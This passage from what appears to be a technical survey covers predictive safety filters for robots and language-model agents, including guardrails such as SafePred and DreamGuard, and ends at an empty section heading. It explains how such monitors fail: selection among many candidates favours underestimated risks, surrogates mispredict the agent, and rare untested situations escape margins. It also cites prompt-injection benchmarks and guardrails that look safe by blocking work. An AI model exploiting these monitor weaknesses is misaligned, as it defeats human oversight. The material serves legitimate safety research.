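Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, splits the pooled score into two parts:

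AUROC_pooled = w · AUROC_within + (1 − w) · AUROC_between,

where w is the share of pairs in which both actions belong to the same situation. At the two tables, w is 0.18. In a dataset with thousands of situations it is close to zero, so the pooled score says almost nothing about the ability to choose. Bulut rebuilt a published probe that reads a reasoning model's first four tokens and predicts whether its answer to a maths problem will be correct. The AUROC was 0.849 across problems and 0.496 among attempts at the same problem.

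Language-model judges have a milder form of this weakness. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Picking the answer with the highest score gave 21 percent of the improvement over random choice that a perfect choice would have given. About two thirds of pairs had tied scores. When the choice was between two answers, asking the judge to compare them directly raised the share of possible improvement from 21 to 61 percent. The reference scores measured general quality, not harm.

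### Picking the lowest prediction favours underestimates

Suppose a filter has K candidates that all have the same true risk, and its predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ. The candidate with the lowest prediction is the one with the largest error in the favourable direction. On average, that error is κσ, where κ is the expected largest value among K independent standard normal variables:

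κ = ∫ x · K φ(x) Φ(x)ᴷ⁻¹ dx.

Here φ is the normal density and Φ is the cumulative probability. The integrand covers the case where one of the K values lands at x and the other K − 1 fall below it. The result is 0.56 for two candidates, 1.03 for four, 1.77 for 16 and about 2.3 for 64.

The filter may also have a gate that passes any action with a predicted risk below 5 percent. If the true risk is 10 percent and σ is 3 percentage points, a single candidate gets through 4.8 percent of the time. With 16 candidates, the lowest prediction averages 4.7 percent, and the candidate with that prediction gets through 54 percent of the time, although every candidate is twice as risky as the gate allows. A threshold calibrated on single proposals is therefore too lenient for the candidate with the lowest predicted risk out of 16.

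Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, a paper on business decisions. The effect weakens when the options' true values differ. According to their correction (2007), the chosen option is overrated by an average of 0.85 standard deviations when three options are equally good, and by 0.54 when their true values are one standard deviation apart. The original paper gave the second figure as 0.22 because of a simulation error.

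Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for candidates that differ. Let s be the standard deviation of the true risks and e that of each candidate's own error. The share of the predicted differences that is real is h² = s²/(s² + e²), and the chosen candidate's risk is underestimated on average by

(1 − h²) · √(s² + e²) · κ.

If s and e are equal, half of the chosen candidate's apparent advantage is real. With 16 candidates, the chosen one looks 2.5e safer than the average candidate but is only 1.25e safer. An error that all candidates share does not affect the comparison between them. If a camera places an obstacle too far away, every movement looks safer than it is and their ranking may not change, but a gate will pass movements it should block.

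The filter can also use the formula to correct its predictions, by multiplying each candidate's distance from the group average by h² before it applies the gate. In the example with equal risks, h² is zero, so the corrected prediction is the average of about 10 percent and the gate blocks all 16. Hu and Tang tested this correction on language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep the best version. With 16 test questions, the winner's measured advantage was 5.0 percentage points too large on average, and the correction brought it within 0.6 points of the true value. Drawing fresh rollouts for the winner would also remove the sampling error, but not the error from the surrogate's mismatch.

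A worst-case bound needs no assumption about the distribution of errors. If every predicted risk is within η of the truth, the chosen candidate's true risk is at most η above its prediction. That prediction is no higher than the best candidate's, which is at most η above the best candidate's true risk. The chosen candidate's true risk is therefore at most 2η above the best candidate's, however many candidates there are. *World Action Planner* (2026) proves a version of this for robots, with an extra term for mistakes in the ranking itself. The bound is only useful if η is small compared with the differences between candidates. *Action Representation for Spatial Generalization in Robot World Models* (2026) points out that a predictor can rank most pairs correctly and still choose a bad action if its errors cluster near the best one.

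### A filter with an exact simulator

*Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, November 2026) measured how accurate a prediction has to be for a filter to choose well. It used vision-language-action policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. On LIBERO-10, a suite of simulated tabletop tasks, the policy π0.5 completed 88.0 percent of episodes, but only 70.5 percent were free of safety violations. The robot committed a violation if it pushed an object not involved in the task more than 5 mm, made contact with a force above 200 newtons, hit its arm against itself, or tilted a carried object too far.

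The policy produces actions in chunks of ten, or half a second of movement, and the robot executes five actions before the policy produces the next chunk. Bolla's filter uses the simulator itself as its world model. It saves the exact state, runs the chunk the policy would have executed and restores the state. If the chunk causes no violation, the filter accepts it. Otherwise, the filter simulates 15 more chunks from the policy and chooses the one with the fewest predicted violations. If all 16 are unsafe, it also simulates two short fallback motions, which lift the gripper about 2 cm, and uses one if that reduces the predicted violations.

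As with CAST's chunks, there is almost no policy error. Only the second half of each forecast can turn out differently, because the policy will have produced a new chunk by then.

The filter raised the share of safe episodes by 11.5 to 25.7 percentage points across all seven combinations of policy and benchmark on LIBERO and LIBERO-Plus, a variant with altered conditions. For π0.5 on LIBERO-10, the share rose from 70.5 to 94.0 percent, while task success fell from 88.0 to 83.0 percent. On three kitchen tasks from another benchmark, RoboCasa, the gain was 30.8 points, but 24 of the 33 episodes the filter made safe came from a coffee task that π0.5 rarely completed.

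### Learned models that detect but barely rank

Bolla then trained six networks, called critics, to predict whether a chunk will cause a violation. The training data were the simulator's labels for all 16 candidates at each of 46,202 decisions. Five critics received the candidate chunk as input, and the sixth received only the state. Bolla tested ranking on contested decisions, which have both safe and unsafe candidates.

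| Predictor | Pooled AUROC | AUROC within a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Critic that sees only the state | 0.864 | 0.5 by construction |
| Five critics that see the candidate | 0.778 to 0.864 | 0.551 to 0.560 |
| Learned model of object movement | not reported | 0.571 |
| Latent world model, on two suites | not reported | 0.46 and 0.45 |

The critic that never saw the action detected danger as well as any of the others, so the pooled score mostly reflected how dangerous the state was. Bolla also found that in contested decisions where the policy's own chunk was unsafe, the best critic picked a safe candidate 56 percent of the time, against 39 percent for a random pick. Training a critic specifically to rank candidates did not help. Cosmos Policy, a model that generates video of the future, predicted the new positions of disturbed objects with a median error of 6.5 mm, which was worse than the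 5.8 mm error from assuming that nothing would move.

These results may depend on the training data, which came from one policy and contained only 1,641 contested decisions, under 4 percent of the total. Giving those decisions more weight made no measurable difference, though Bolla suggests that a larger number of distinct ones might.

Learned models have chosen better in other settings. In *DiVeR* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a verifier trained mostly on states where the policy's candidate actions differ widely, such as the moment before a grasp, improved task success by up to 3.4 percent over the strongest competing method. In *MA-WAM* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a learned world model chose among eight joint actions for teams of simulated agents and beat random choice in 23 of 30 settings. Both studies measured task success, so neither shows that a learned model can pick the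 safe action.

### Why a small median error can mislead

An explicit simulation can also rank actions badly if it starts from the wrong state. Bolla shifted the object positions that the simulator received by random amounts. At a median error of 2.35 mm on LIBERO-Spatial, another suite of tabletop tasks, the filter still recognised unsafe chunks with an AUROC of 0.95. But where a safe alternative existed, it found one only 61 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent without the shifts and 28 percent for random choice. An error of a few millimetres rarely makes the simulation miss an imminent collision, but it can easily reverse the ranking of two movements that pass close to the same cup.

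In complete episodes, a median error of 3.18 mm removed 70 percent of the safety gain on LIBERO-Spatial and 34 percent on LIBERO-10. The second figure is uncertain because its confidence interval overlaps with that of the exact state. Part of the loss came from the 5 mm rule, because a large position error can make an object appear to have moved too far already, and the filter then can't register a new violation. Without this effect, the losses were 39 and 21 percent.

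Real estimators did worse than their median errors suggested. A network that estimates positions from camera images had a median error of 0.56 mm on objects outside the task. The safety gain with this network was 6.5 points smaller than with random errors of nearly the same median, 0.53 mm, because the network made more large errors. One in ten of its errors exceeded 3.4 mm, compared with about 1 mm for normally distributed errors with a similar median. Its errors were even larger for the objects the robot was handling, and at a quarter of decisions they made a constraint look already violated.

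FoundationPose, a widely used position tracker, had median errors below 1.3 mm on LIBERO-Spatial, but with its estimates the filter kept only 31 percent of the rescues it made with the true positions. A designer therefore needs to know how large the worst errors are, especially for objects the robot touches.

### How much the fallback contributes

For π0.5, the filter could have done nearly as well without ranking the policy's candidates. Bolla ran each part of the filter separately:

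| Version of the filter | Gain on LIBERO-Spatial | Gain on LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete filter | 11.5 points | 23.5 points |
| Fallback motions, no ranking | 10.7 points | 20.0 points |
| Ranking, no fallback motions | 5.7 points | 14.0 points |

Drawing more candidates would not close the gap. In more than 40 percent of the cases where the policy's first chunk was unsafe, none of 64 candidates was safe. The candidates come from the same policy and tend to share its mistakes. Where all 64 had failed, small deliberate changes to the first chunk produced a safe one in 77 percent of decisions, while drawing another 64 candidates produced one in 6 percent. For this policy, a filter builder would gain more from a reliable fallback than from a better ranking model, though the fallback-only version reduced task success on LIBERO-10 slightly more than the complete filter did. Bolla did not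 repeat the comparison with the other policies.

All of these results come from simulation, and the filter needs a simulator that can restore a state exactly. When the first chunk was unsafe, a check took 5 to 8 seconds, while the robot executes a chunk's five actions in a quarter of a second. The offline tests of position error used very few cases, with only 18 decisions in one comparison. Friction also has to be accurate. On LIBERO-10, a 10 percent error in friction harmed selection more than a 9 mm error in position.

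### Value-filtered decoding

A language model chooses among thousands of candidate tokens at every step. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, use a predicted probability of safety to exclude some of them. Their value function V is the probability that the finished response will be safe, given the prompt and the text so far, if the original model (the base model) writes the rest. The method removes every next token whose value would be below a threshold c and samples from the remaining ones in their original proportions:

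π_c(y) = π(y) / Z if V(y) ≥ c, and 0 otherwise,

where π(y) is the base model's probability for token y and Z is the total probability of the tokens that pass.

The main alternative multiplies each token's probability by exp(λV), so that safer tokens become more likely and λ sets the strength. In this invented example, the model is about to write the first word of its answer:

| First word | Base model | Value | Threshold of 0.8 | Exponential weighting, λ = 10 |
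|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.04 |
| "I" | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| "To" | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.19 |

The threshold excludes "Sure" and keeps the 3 to 2 ratio between the other two words. Exponential weighting leaves "Sure" possible and changes that ratio, even though both words are acceptable.

If the values are exact, the threshold guarantees that, from any text the method has produced, the response will end safely with probability at least c. The current value is the average value of the base model's next tokens, so if it is at least c, at least one next token must pass. Removing the tokens below c can only raise the average, and the same is true at every later step, so filtering never lowers the probability of a safe ending below the current value. With exact values, any threshold above zero would in fact block every unsafe ending, because the value after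 the last token is either 0 or 1. In practice, the values come from a probe on the model's hidden states, and the probe makes errors.

### How value errors affect the choice

Einbinder and colleagues calculate how far, in total variation distance, an error of at most η in each value can shift each method's distribution from the one it would have with exact values.

With exponential weighting, the error multiplies each token's weight by a factor between e^(−λη) and e^(λη). The worst case raises one group of tokens as far as possible and lowers all the others, and the distance is at most

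tanh(λη/2).

For λ = 10 and η = 0.1, this is tanh(0.5), or about 0.46. The change in probability reaches this limit when the raised group starts with a probability of 1/(1 + e), or 0.27. The error multiplies the group's weight by 2.72 and every other weight by 0.37, which increases the group's probability to 0.73.

With a threshold, an error matters only if it moves a token across c. Let M₊ be the base model's probability for tokens with values from c up to c + η, and M₋ its probability for tokens from c − η up to c. The worst-case distance is the larger of

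M₊ / Z and M₋ / (Z − M₊ + M₋).

In the table, only "To" passes by less than 0.1. Its probability is 0.20 and Z is 0.50, so the worst case is 0.40, slightly better than 0.46. If the value of "To" were 0.95, no error of up to 0.1 could change anything, so the distance would be zero. If the value of "I" were 0.88, an error could remove that word and leave only "To". That would move 0.60 of the probability, more than exponential weighting could with these settings.

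The threshold is therefore more robust when fewer tokens have values near it. A weaker exponential weighting is also robust, but only because it responds less to the predictions, so it also filters less. With λ = 1, the bound drops to 0.05, but "Sure" keeps a probability of 0.42. A large distance doesn't necessarily mean a large loss of safety. For example, with a threshold of 0.8 and errors of at most 0.1, every token that passes has a true value of at least 0.7.

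The selection effect applies here too. The software draws a token and, if it fails, draws up to 39 more, accepting the first that passes. If none passes, it takes the one with the highest estimated value. When the true values of all the available tokens are below the threshold, each extra draw is another chance for an error to let one through. The same is true of an agent guardrail that returns an action for revision until a version passes.

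### A guarantee against needless interventions

Einbinder and colleagues want to leave responses alone that would have been safe anyway. With exact values, they prove a limit on how often the filter disturbs such a response. If a prompt leads to a safe response with probability p, the value of a safe response falls below c at some point with probability at most

c/(1 − c) · (1 − p)/p.

For p = 0.9, this is 11 percent at a threshold of 0.5 and 44 percent at a threshold of 0.8. The proof uses the odds of harm, (1 − V)/V. Among safe responses, these odds stay constant on average, which limits the chance that they ever rise by a large factor.

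When the values are estimated, the designer calibrates the threshold instead. The designer takes safe responses from the base model, records the lowest estimated value in each, and sets the threshold so that the filter disturbs at most a chosen share α of new safe responses. This guarantee rests on the ranking argument of conformal prediction, so it holds for any probe, however poor. If a probe gave every text the same value, the filter would never intervene, which would satisfy the guarantee but stop no harmful responses. To limit missed harms, the designer would have to calibrate the threshold on harmful responses, as with the payroll filter.

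The experiments used three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters or fewer and three sets of user requests, many of them harmful. A Llama model judged whether the responses were safe. In one comparison, Einbinder and colleagues matched the two methods as closely as they could:

| Requests | Safe without a filter | Threshold | Exponential weighting | Needless interventions allowed (α) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
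| HH-RLHF | 84% | 93.5% | 90.5% | 45% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76% | 93.5% | 79.5% | 85% |
| BeaverTails | 86% | 92.5% | 88.5% | 65% |

The threshold gave safer responses on all three datasets, but it allows the filter to disturb between 45 and 85 percent of the responses that were already safe (last column). With α at 5 percent, between 81 and 85 percent of all responses stayed unchanged, but safety did not measurably improve on HH-RLHF or BeaverTails, the two sets with published figures. The exponential method also ran at λ = 0.2, the mildest setting in the study. The judge that scored the responses had also labelled the probe's training data, so the results can't reveal harms that this judge overlooks.

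Adding random noise to the estimated values hardly changed the ranking of the methods. Across five noise levels, including none, and three sets of requests, the threshold did better in 14 of 15 cases. However, the noise was new at every token, so it could partly cancel out over a response. The experiment did not test consistent errors, such as a probe underestimating one kind of harm at every token.

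The values also assume that the base model will write the rest of the response, but the deployed policy is the base model together with the filter, which will keep removing tokens. This mismatch is harmless when the values are exact, because the filtered continuation is then at least as safe as the predicted one, but there is no such guarantee when the values are estimated. The probe was trained and calibrated on the base model's own responses, and after an intervention the text may be one that the base model would rarely have written. In one published example, the base model answered a request about Molotov cocktails safely, but the filtered answer was unsafe.

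## Testing the filter on language-model agents

Since 2025, several research groups have built guardrails that forecast the consequences of an agent's action before the agent takes it. Most tests of these guardrails run the complete system and count how often the agent does harm. That count shows whether the guardrail helps, but not whether its forecasts were right or whether a wrong forecast came from errors about the agent, the environment or what counts as harm.

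### SafePred

Chen and colleagues built SafePred for agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. Before each action, a language model receives a text description of the screen, the proposed action, the user's task, the agent's plan, its last few steps and a list of safety policies. In a single reply, it predicts the next screen, assesses the action's longer-term effect and names any policy the action would break. These predicted violations determine a risk score. If the score is above a threshold, the agent receives an explanation, revises its plan and proposes another action.

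For the longer-term forecast, the model judges whether the action moves the task forward or creates an obstacle that nobody can undo. It doesn't simulate each step, because Chen and colleagues consider such simulation unreliable on changing screens. In one of their examples, an agent changes the computer's main Python version to get one project running, which breaks other software that depends on the old version. This kind of forecast requires little knowledge of the agent's later choices, but it is less suited to a harm that depends on which command the agent picks three steps later.

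In the main tests of SafePred, GPT-4o was the agent and Qwen3-Max the predictor. On OS-Harm, a set of desktop tasks, SafePred raised the share of tasks in which the agent followed the safety policies from 87 to 99 percent, and task success from 22 to 35 percent. On WASP, which hides malicious instructions in web pages, compliance rose from 54.8 to 97.6 percent and success from 63.1 to 97.6 percent. SafePred also increased token use on OS-Harm from about 133,000 to 248,000 per task and tripled the running time.

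The evidence on delayed harm is much thinner. Chen and colleagues classed 44 of the OS-Harm tasks as carrying long-term risk, and the unguarded agent already complied in 93.2 percent of them, so SafePred's perfect score is an improvement of three tasks. The choice of predictor also matters. With an 8-billion-parameter model trained on larger models' forecasts, compliance on OS-Harm was 94 percent, but task success was only 23 percent, about the same as with no guardrail. Even these figures may be optimistic, because the small model's training examples also came from OS-Harm.

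### DreamGuard

DreamGuard, by Lin and colleagues, makes its forecasts without generating text. A frozen language model converts the task, the latest observation and the proposed action into lists of numbers. A small recurrent network, which keeps a running summary of the session, then predicts the summary after the action. DreamGuard computes two scores from this prediction, one for immediate harm and one for risk that is building up.

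The build-up score is trained to predict harm up to three steps ahead. Its training target is 1 for a harmful step and the step just before it, 0.51 two steps before, 0.26 three steps before and zero any earlier. The network learns which situations came shortly before harm in recorded sessions and never simulates the agent's next command, so the agents in those recordings serve as its surrogate policy.

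The gate blocks an action if the immediate score is high and holds it if the two scores together are high. Lin and colleagues set both thresholds using the highest score from each session in a safe set. As with other thresholds calibrated on safe data, this limits false alarms but not missed harms. The limit also didn't carry over to new data. DreamGuard raised a false alarm in 3.7 percent of safe sessions on SafetyDrift, the benchmark used for training and calibration, but in between 9.8 and 29.4 percent on three other benchmarks with the same thresholds.

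Predicting the next state reduced false alarms on one benchmark. When the network scored the current state instead, it detected about as many unsafe sessions, but the false-alarm rate rose from 9.8 to 25.4 percent.

Lin and colleagues also compared guardrails live, with GPT-5.1 as the agent and simulated tools. The counts below follow from their percentages:

| Guardrail | Unsafe cases stopped or avoided (of 48) | Benign tasks completed (of 52) |
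|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 49 |
| SafePred | 20 | 35 |
| TS-Guard | 32 | 47 |
| DreamGuard | 35 | 47 |

SafePred did far worse here than in its own paper. It prevented 11 more unsafe outcomes but lost 14 benign tasks. It may have done worse partly because Chen and colleagues designed it for screens, not tool calls. DreamGuard beat TS-Guard, which judges actions without forecasting, by only three cases, too few to show that forecasting explains the difference.

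### Four other predictive guardrails

*SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) predicts the state after a tool call and which tools would be dangerous in that state. The system removes those tools before the agent chooses its next action, and it blocks the current call if the predicted state is unsafe. With GPT-4o as the agent on ToolEmu, a benchmark with simulated tools, the safety score rose from 0.42 to 0.99 and the usefulness score fell from 0.25 to 0.22. Removing a tool also makes the prediction less dependent on the agent's later choices, because the agent can no longer choose that tool.

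*JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to summarize what the agent will probably do next and then use the summary to help judge the session. Across four benchmarks, the paper reports an average attack success rate of 7.1 percent, compared with 39.7 percent without a guardrail.

For agents that operate a phone, *SeerGuard* (2026) describes a system that first screens the user's instruction for malicious intent. It then predicts what each tap or other action means and what screen would follow, aiming to stop risky actions before they run.

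*ProbGuard*, first released as Pro2Guard, estimates the chance of a later violation from counts of how often one simplified state follows another. Its experiments covered household robots and self-driving cars, and the paper concludes that the method can improve safety while preserving task performance.

SafePred, DreamGuard, SafeMCP and JANUS each used a predictor that was separate from the agent it guarded. Xiong and colleagues, for example, trained their predictor on simulated sessions of a 122-billion-parameter model and tested it on a 32-billion-parameter agent. All four systems therefore had some policy mismatch, but none of the papers measured how much of the error the mismatch caused.

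### Optional advice and enforced gates

In November 2026, Zhao and colleagues published a study of how much influence a forecast should have, comparing three arrangements. In the first, the agent acted without forecasts. In the second, it could request a forecast and was free to ignore it. In the third, a gate checked every eligible action and blocked any whose predicted risk was too high. The agent was then asked for a replacement, which the gate also checked.

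Four models acted as agents, and each made its own forecasts. The digital tasks came from HarnessAudit, whose safety score drops when an agent oversteps limits on tools, resources or information. The completion score includes credit for partly finished work.

| Acting model | Safety: none / optional / gate | Completion: none / optional / gate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.81 / 73.40 / 85.10 | 83.63 / 84.42 / 82.41 |
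| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.51 / 70.12 / 72.20 | 88.07 / 88.21 / 88.16 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.41 / 62.54 / 74.50 | 85.69 / 84.22 / 77.26 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.51 / 75.12 / 78.29 | 89.81 / 83.31 / 85.15 |

The gate raised the safety score of all four models, by 2.7 to 10.1 points, while optional advice had no consistent effect. Completion fell clearly under the gate for GLM and GPT but hardly changed for the other two models.

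The household tasks came from IS-Bench. The first set of figures gives the percentage of runs confirmed as both successful and safe:

| Acting model | Safe success: none / optional / gate | Any success: none / optional / gate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 22.98 / 24.22 / 22.36 | 77.64 / 77.64 / 77.64 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 20.38 / 20.00 / 32.98 | 96.18 / 96.80 / 92.55 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 28.29 / 28.86 / 21.15 | 98.68 / 96.64 / 94.23 |
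| GPT-5.6-Terra | 27.50 / 22.00 / 26.00 | 97.50 / 95.00 / 94.00 |

Here the gate helped only Gemini. Some of the differences are probably due to chance. GPT-5.6-Terra never asked for a forecast in the household tasks, yet its safe success was 5.5 points lower when it had the option. The small drops for Qwen and GPT under the gate are therefore weak evidence of a real effect. In the digital tasks, Qwen's rise to 85.1 for safety is much larger than the variation among its three separate baselines without forecasts, which scored between 76.8 and 78.8.

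Optional advice roughly doubled token use in the digital tasks, while the gate increased it 6.3-fold. Agents asked for advice in 25 to 47 percent of these tasks and usually changed their next action afterwards, but by the study's measure at most 20 percent of the changes corrected an unsafe action.

### When another model makes the forecast

Zhao and colleagues repeated the digital tests with Qwen3.5-27B as the agent and other models as the forecaster. Each change below is relative to that setup's own baseline:

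| Forecaster | Safety with optional advice | Safety with gate | Completion with gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B (same model) | −3.4 | +8.3 | −1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −4.8 | +3.7 | −2.5 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | −5.9 | +2.7 | −1.1 |

The gate helped most when the agent's own model made the forecasts. Policy mismatch could explain this, since a model may predict its own behaviour better than another model's. But the forecasters may also differ in how they interpret the safety rules or in how many actions they block, and the study tested only one agent this way. Like SafePred, even the same-model forecaster predicted the next step and summarised later risks, rather than rolling out the deployed policy command by command.

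### Forecasts several steps ahead

Zhao and colleagues used recorded sessions to test the seven prediction models on risks up to six actions ahead in the digital tasks and three in the household tasks. Beyond the first action, several models had much lower recall (the share of risky actions they flagged), even when their overall accuracy stayed fairly stable. But Qwen-AgentWorld, a model built to simulate agent environments, lost comparatively little recall in the digital tasks, and some models' recall rose again at later steps in the household tasks.

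Writing out the intermediate steps didn't reliably help. For Qwen3.5-27B at six actions ahead, with the full safety rules in its prompt, step-by-step prediction gave higher accuracy but lower recall than asking about the sixth action directly.

The forecaster is given the agent's first action, so policy mismatch can't cause an error there. For every later action, it also has to predict what the agent will choose. Policy mismatch may therefore cause part of the drop in recall, but errors in predicting the environment also build up over several steps, and the forecaster may misjudge a situation that it predicted correctly.

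Randomness also lowers recall. Each recorded session shows only one of the ways the agent might have continued. Suppose the agent's fourth action is risky in 30 percent of continuations from the same point. A forecaster that estimates this probability exactly but must answer yes or no will be right most often by answering no. It will then miss every risky case, even though its model of the agent is perfect.

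### Corrupted forecasts and sandbox checks

To find out whether agents use the content of a forecast, Zhao and colleagues altered the forecasts in the gated digital tasks. They also replaced the forecast with the result of running the proposed action in a separate copy of the environment. These are the scores for Qwen3.5-27B:

| What the gate and agent received | Safety | Completion |
|---|---|---|
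| No forecast and no gate | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal forecast | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Explanation replaced with unrelated text | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Risk judgement reversed | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Sandbox result | 84.7 | 78.3 |

The unrelated text improved the safety score but made the agent finish less of its work. Zhao and colleagues conclude that safety can improve without the agent using the forecast's content. However, the test kept the forecaster's original yes-or-no risk judgement, so the gate could still block the right actions. The result shows that the safety gain did not require the explanation, but it may still have depended on the risk judgement.

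A guardrail can score very high on safety just by preventing the agent from completing tasks. When the judgement was reversed, the gate tended to block actions with a low predicted risk and pass those with a high one, yet the safety score rose to 90.1 because the agent completed almost nothing. For Gemini-3.7-Flash, the same change produced a perfect safety score of 100 and a completion score of 4.7.

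Sandbox checks removed most of the environment error for the action being checked, but violations remained. For Qwen and GLM, the safety score was slightly lower than with normal forecasts. For Gemini, the score rose from 72.2 to 82.4, so inaccurate forecasts of the immediate result may have been a real problem for that model. Zhao and colleagues attribute the remaining violations to later decisions that didn't respect what the checks had shown. Since the gate also checks later actions, some violations may instead come from actions that weren't eligible for checking or from rules the checks didn't cover. The published scores don't separate these causes.

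One recorded household session shows how errors can combine. An agent proposed pouring water into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked the action, and the forecaster advised switching off the strip first. The agent tried, but the simulator didn't support switching it off. When the agent proposed pouring again, the forecaster still noted the live strip but rated the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7. The gate let the action through, and the run failed its safety check. The advice was wrong about the environment, and the second risk score was too low. A better prediction of the agent's behaviour would not have corrected either mistake.

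### Separating the sources of error

Xiong and colleagues have come closest to measuring how much wrong forecasts weaken a filter. They gave the judging step of JANUS a summary of what really happened next instead of the model's prediction. Across three benchmarks, the average attack success rate fell from 7.2 to 5.2 percent, so better forecasts alone would not have stopped every attack. With no summary, the rate was 12.3 percent, but some of that increase may have occurred because the model had been trained to judge with one. The true summary corrects predictions of both the agent's actions and the tools' replies, so the test can't separate policy error from environment error.

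A designer can separate them by continuing the same sessions in different ways. For the payroll filter, the tester cuts recorded sessions as in the count of missed harms and saves the text and the file system at each cut. The proposed action then runs, followed by many continuations in each of four combinations. The harm rates below are invented:

| Who chooses the later commands | What replies to the commands | Harmful continuations |
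|---|---|---|
| Deployed assistant | Sandbox | 8% |
| Small model | Sandbox | 3% |
| Deployed assistant | Predicted file system | 7% |
| Small model | Predicted file system | 2% |

The filter uses the last combination and predicts a risk of 2 percent, but the true risk is close to 8 percent. Replacing only the assistant lowers the harm rate by 5 points, and replacing only the file system lowers it by 1 point. Policy mismatch therefore causes most of the error in this example. In real tests, the two effects may not add up to the total. For instance, the small model might create a public link only after a certain reply from the predicted file system, so the harm would depend on both stand-ins.

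The tester should calculate these differences for each starting point as well as on average. Running many continuations from each point also separates the agent's randomness from the surrogate's errors, which a single recorded continuation can't do. A second batch of continuations from the deployed assistant shows how much the results vary by chance. The test needs as many sessions as any other comparison of two models' continuations.

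One judge again labels all the continuations without knowing their origin, and people check a sample of its labels from the first combination. If they disagree with the judge, the judge is wrong, because both see the same text and files.

The sandbox is also a stand-in for the real environment. It can't reproduce how a colleague would answer an email, and it may lack a background service that changes folder permissions. The tester should separately report cases that depend on such effects, because even the first combination may give the wrong harm rate for them.

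### Testing complete sessions

A large forecasting error may not change any decision, and a small one near the threshold may change many. Blocking an action also alters everything the agent does afterwards. The designer therefore needs a second experiment that runs complete sandbox sessions with different versions of the filter:

| Version | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|
| No filter, repeated several times | The baseline and its chance variation |
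| Judge without a forecast | The benefit of looking ahead |
| Surrogate policy in the predicted environment | The filter as designed |
| Deployed policy in the predicted environment | The effect of policy mismatch |
| Deployed policy in a sandbox | The further effect of environment error |
| Random blocking | The effect of interruption alone |

Forecasting with the deployed policy may be far too slow for everyday use, but it is practical in a limited test. The tester should adjust the thresholds on separate sessions until the versions with a judge block the same share of actions. Otherwise, a version may seem to forecast better only because it blocks more actions.

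For the random control, the tester pairs each filtered session with another session on the same task. The control blocks the same number of actions, counting repeated attempts, but picks them at random from those the filter would check. In both sessions, the agent receives the same short request to try something else when an action is blocked. Suppose the safety score is 77 without a filter, 85 with the filter and 82 with random blocking. Interruption then accounts for five of the filter's eight-point gain, and the choice of which actions to block accounts for the other three.

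A blocked action has no visible outcome, so the session alone doesn't show whether the block prevented harm. The tester can save the state at every block and later replay the action in a sandbox with the filter off to see how many blocks were false alarms. The tester should also replay a sample of the approved actions, because a later block may have prevented the harm that a mistaken approval would have caused.

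The results should report missed harms as a share of all harmful proposals, separately from overall accuracy, and the share of tasks the agent completed safely. Sessions stopped by the filter count as unfinished, since stopping had the lowest failure rate in Pandya and colleagues' driving test only because it ended the simulation.

Cost measurements should cover the whole session, including the agent's retries, because the cost of a single check can make a filter look cheaper or more expensive than it is. Zhao and colleagues' gate caused extra forecasts and replanning, while SafeMCP reduced the total cost of one set of tests from $2.42 to $1.50 because the agents took fewer steps.

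If, at the same blocking rate, the filter misses at least as many harms with the deployed policy's forecasts as with the surrogate's, making the surrogate imitate the agent more closely is unlikely to help. The designer would do better to improve the judge or the model of the environment.

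## Reusing a margin after the policy changes

Suppose the company replaces the office assistant's language model and keeps the small model that predicts its behaviour. The filter still runs, but its margin came from sessions with the old assistant. The company can keep that margin only if it was large enough for every policy in a class that includes the new one.

### A definition

Let p_π(s, a) be the true probability of a violation within the next n steps if the system takes action a in state s and policy π chooses the later actions. Let q(s, a) be the surrogate's prediction. For a class of policies Π, define

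m(Π) = the largest value of p_π(s, a) − q(s, a),

taken over every policy π in Π and every state and proposed action that the filtered system can reach. A margin m is transferable across Π if it is at least m(Π). The filter accepts an action only when

q(s, a) + m ≤ θ,

where θ is the tolerated risk. Every accepted action then has a true risk of at most θ, whichever member of Π is running.

The set of reachable states depends on the margin, because the margin affects which actions the filter blocks. A designer can avoid this circularity by including in the set every state the system could reach under any sequence of filter decisions.

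A transferable margin can make the filter stricter than necessary even when the policy never changes. If the surrogate underestimates the risk of three versions of the assistant by at most 1, 2 and 3.5 percentage points, the margin for all three is 3.5 points. With a limit of 5 percent, the filter then accepts predicted risks only up to 1.5 percent. A margin for the first version alone would let it accept up to 4 percent.

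### Why no useful margin covers every policy

Two assistants could behave identically in every test session but differ in one situation that no test included, such as a payroll file arriving on the last working day of the year. After moving the file, assistant A stops and assistant B always creates a public link. The small model predicts no risk in either case.

The test results are the same for both assistants, so any method that computes a margin from those results gives both the same margin. A margin of zero is enough for A, but B needs a margin of 1, at which the filter accepts nothing.

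An unrestricted class contains a policy like B for every action after which harm is still possible within the horizon. Let q_min be the lowest risk that the surrogate predicts for any such action. The margin must be at least 1 − q_min. The prediction plus the margin is then at least 1 for every such action, so the filter rejects them all.

More testing makes such a gap less likely but doesn't rule it out. If a situation occurs in one session out of 10,000, a test of 3,000 random sessions has a 74 percent chance of missing it. A low average error also doesn't limit how large the error can be in the worst state.

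### What the class has to guarantee

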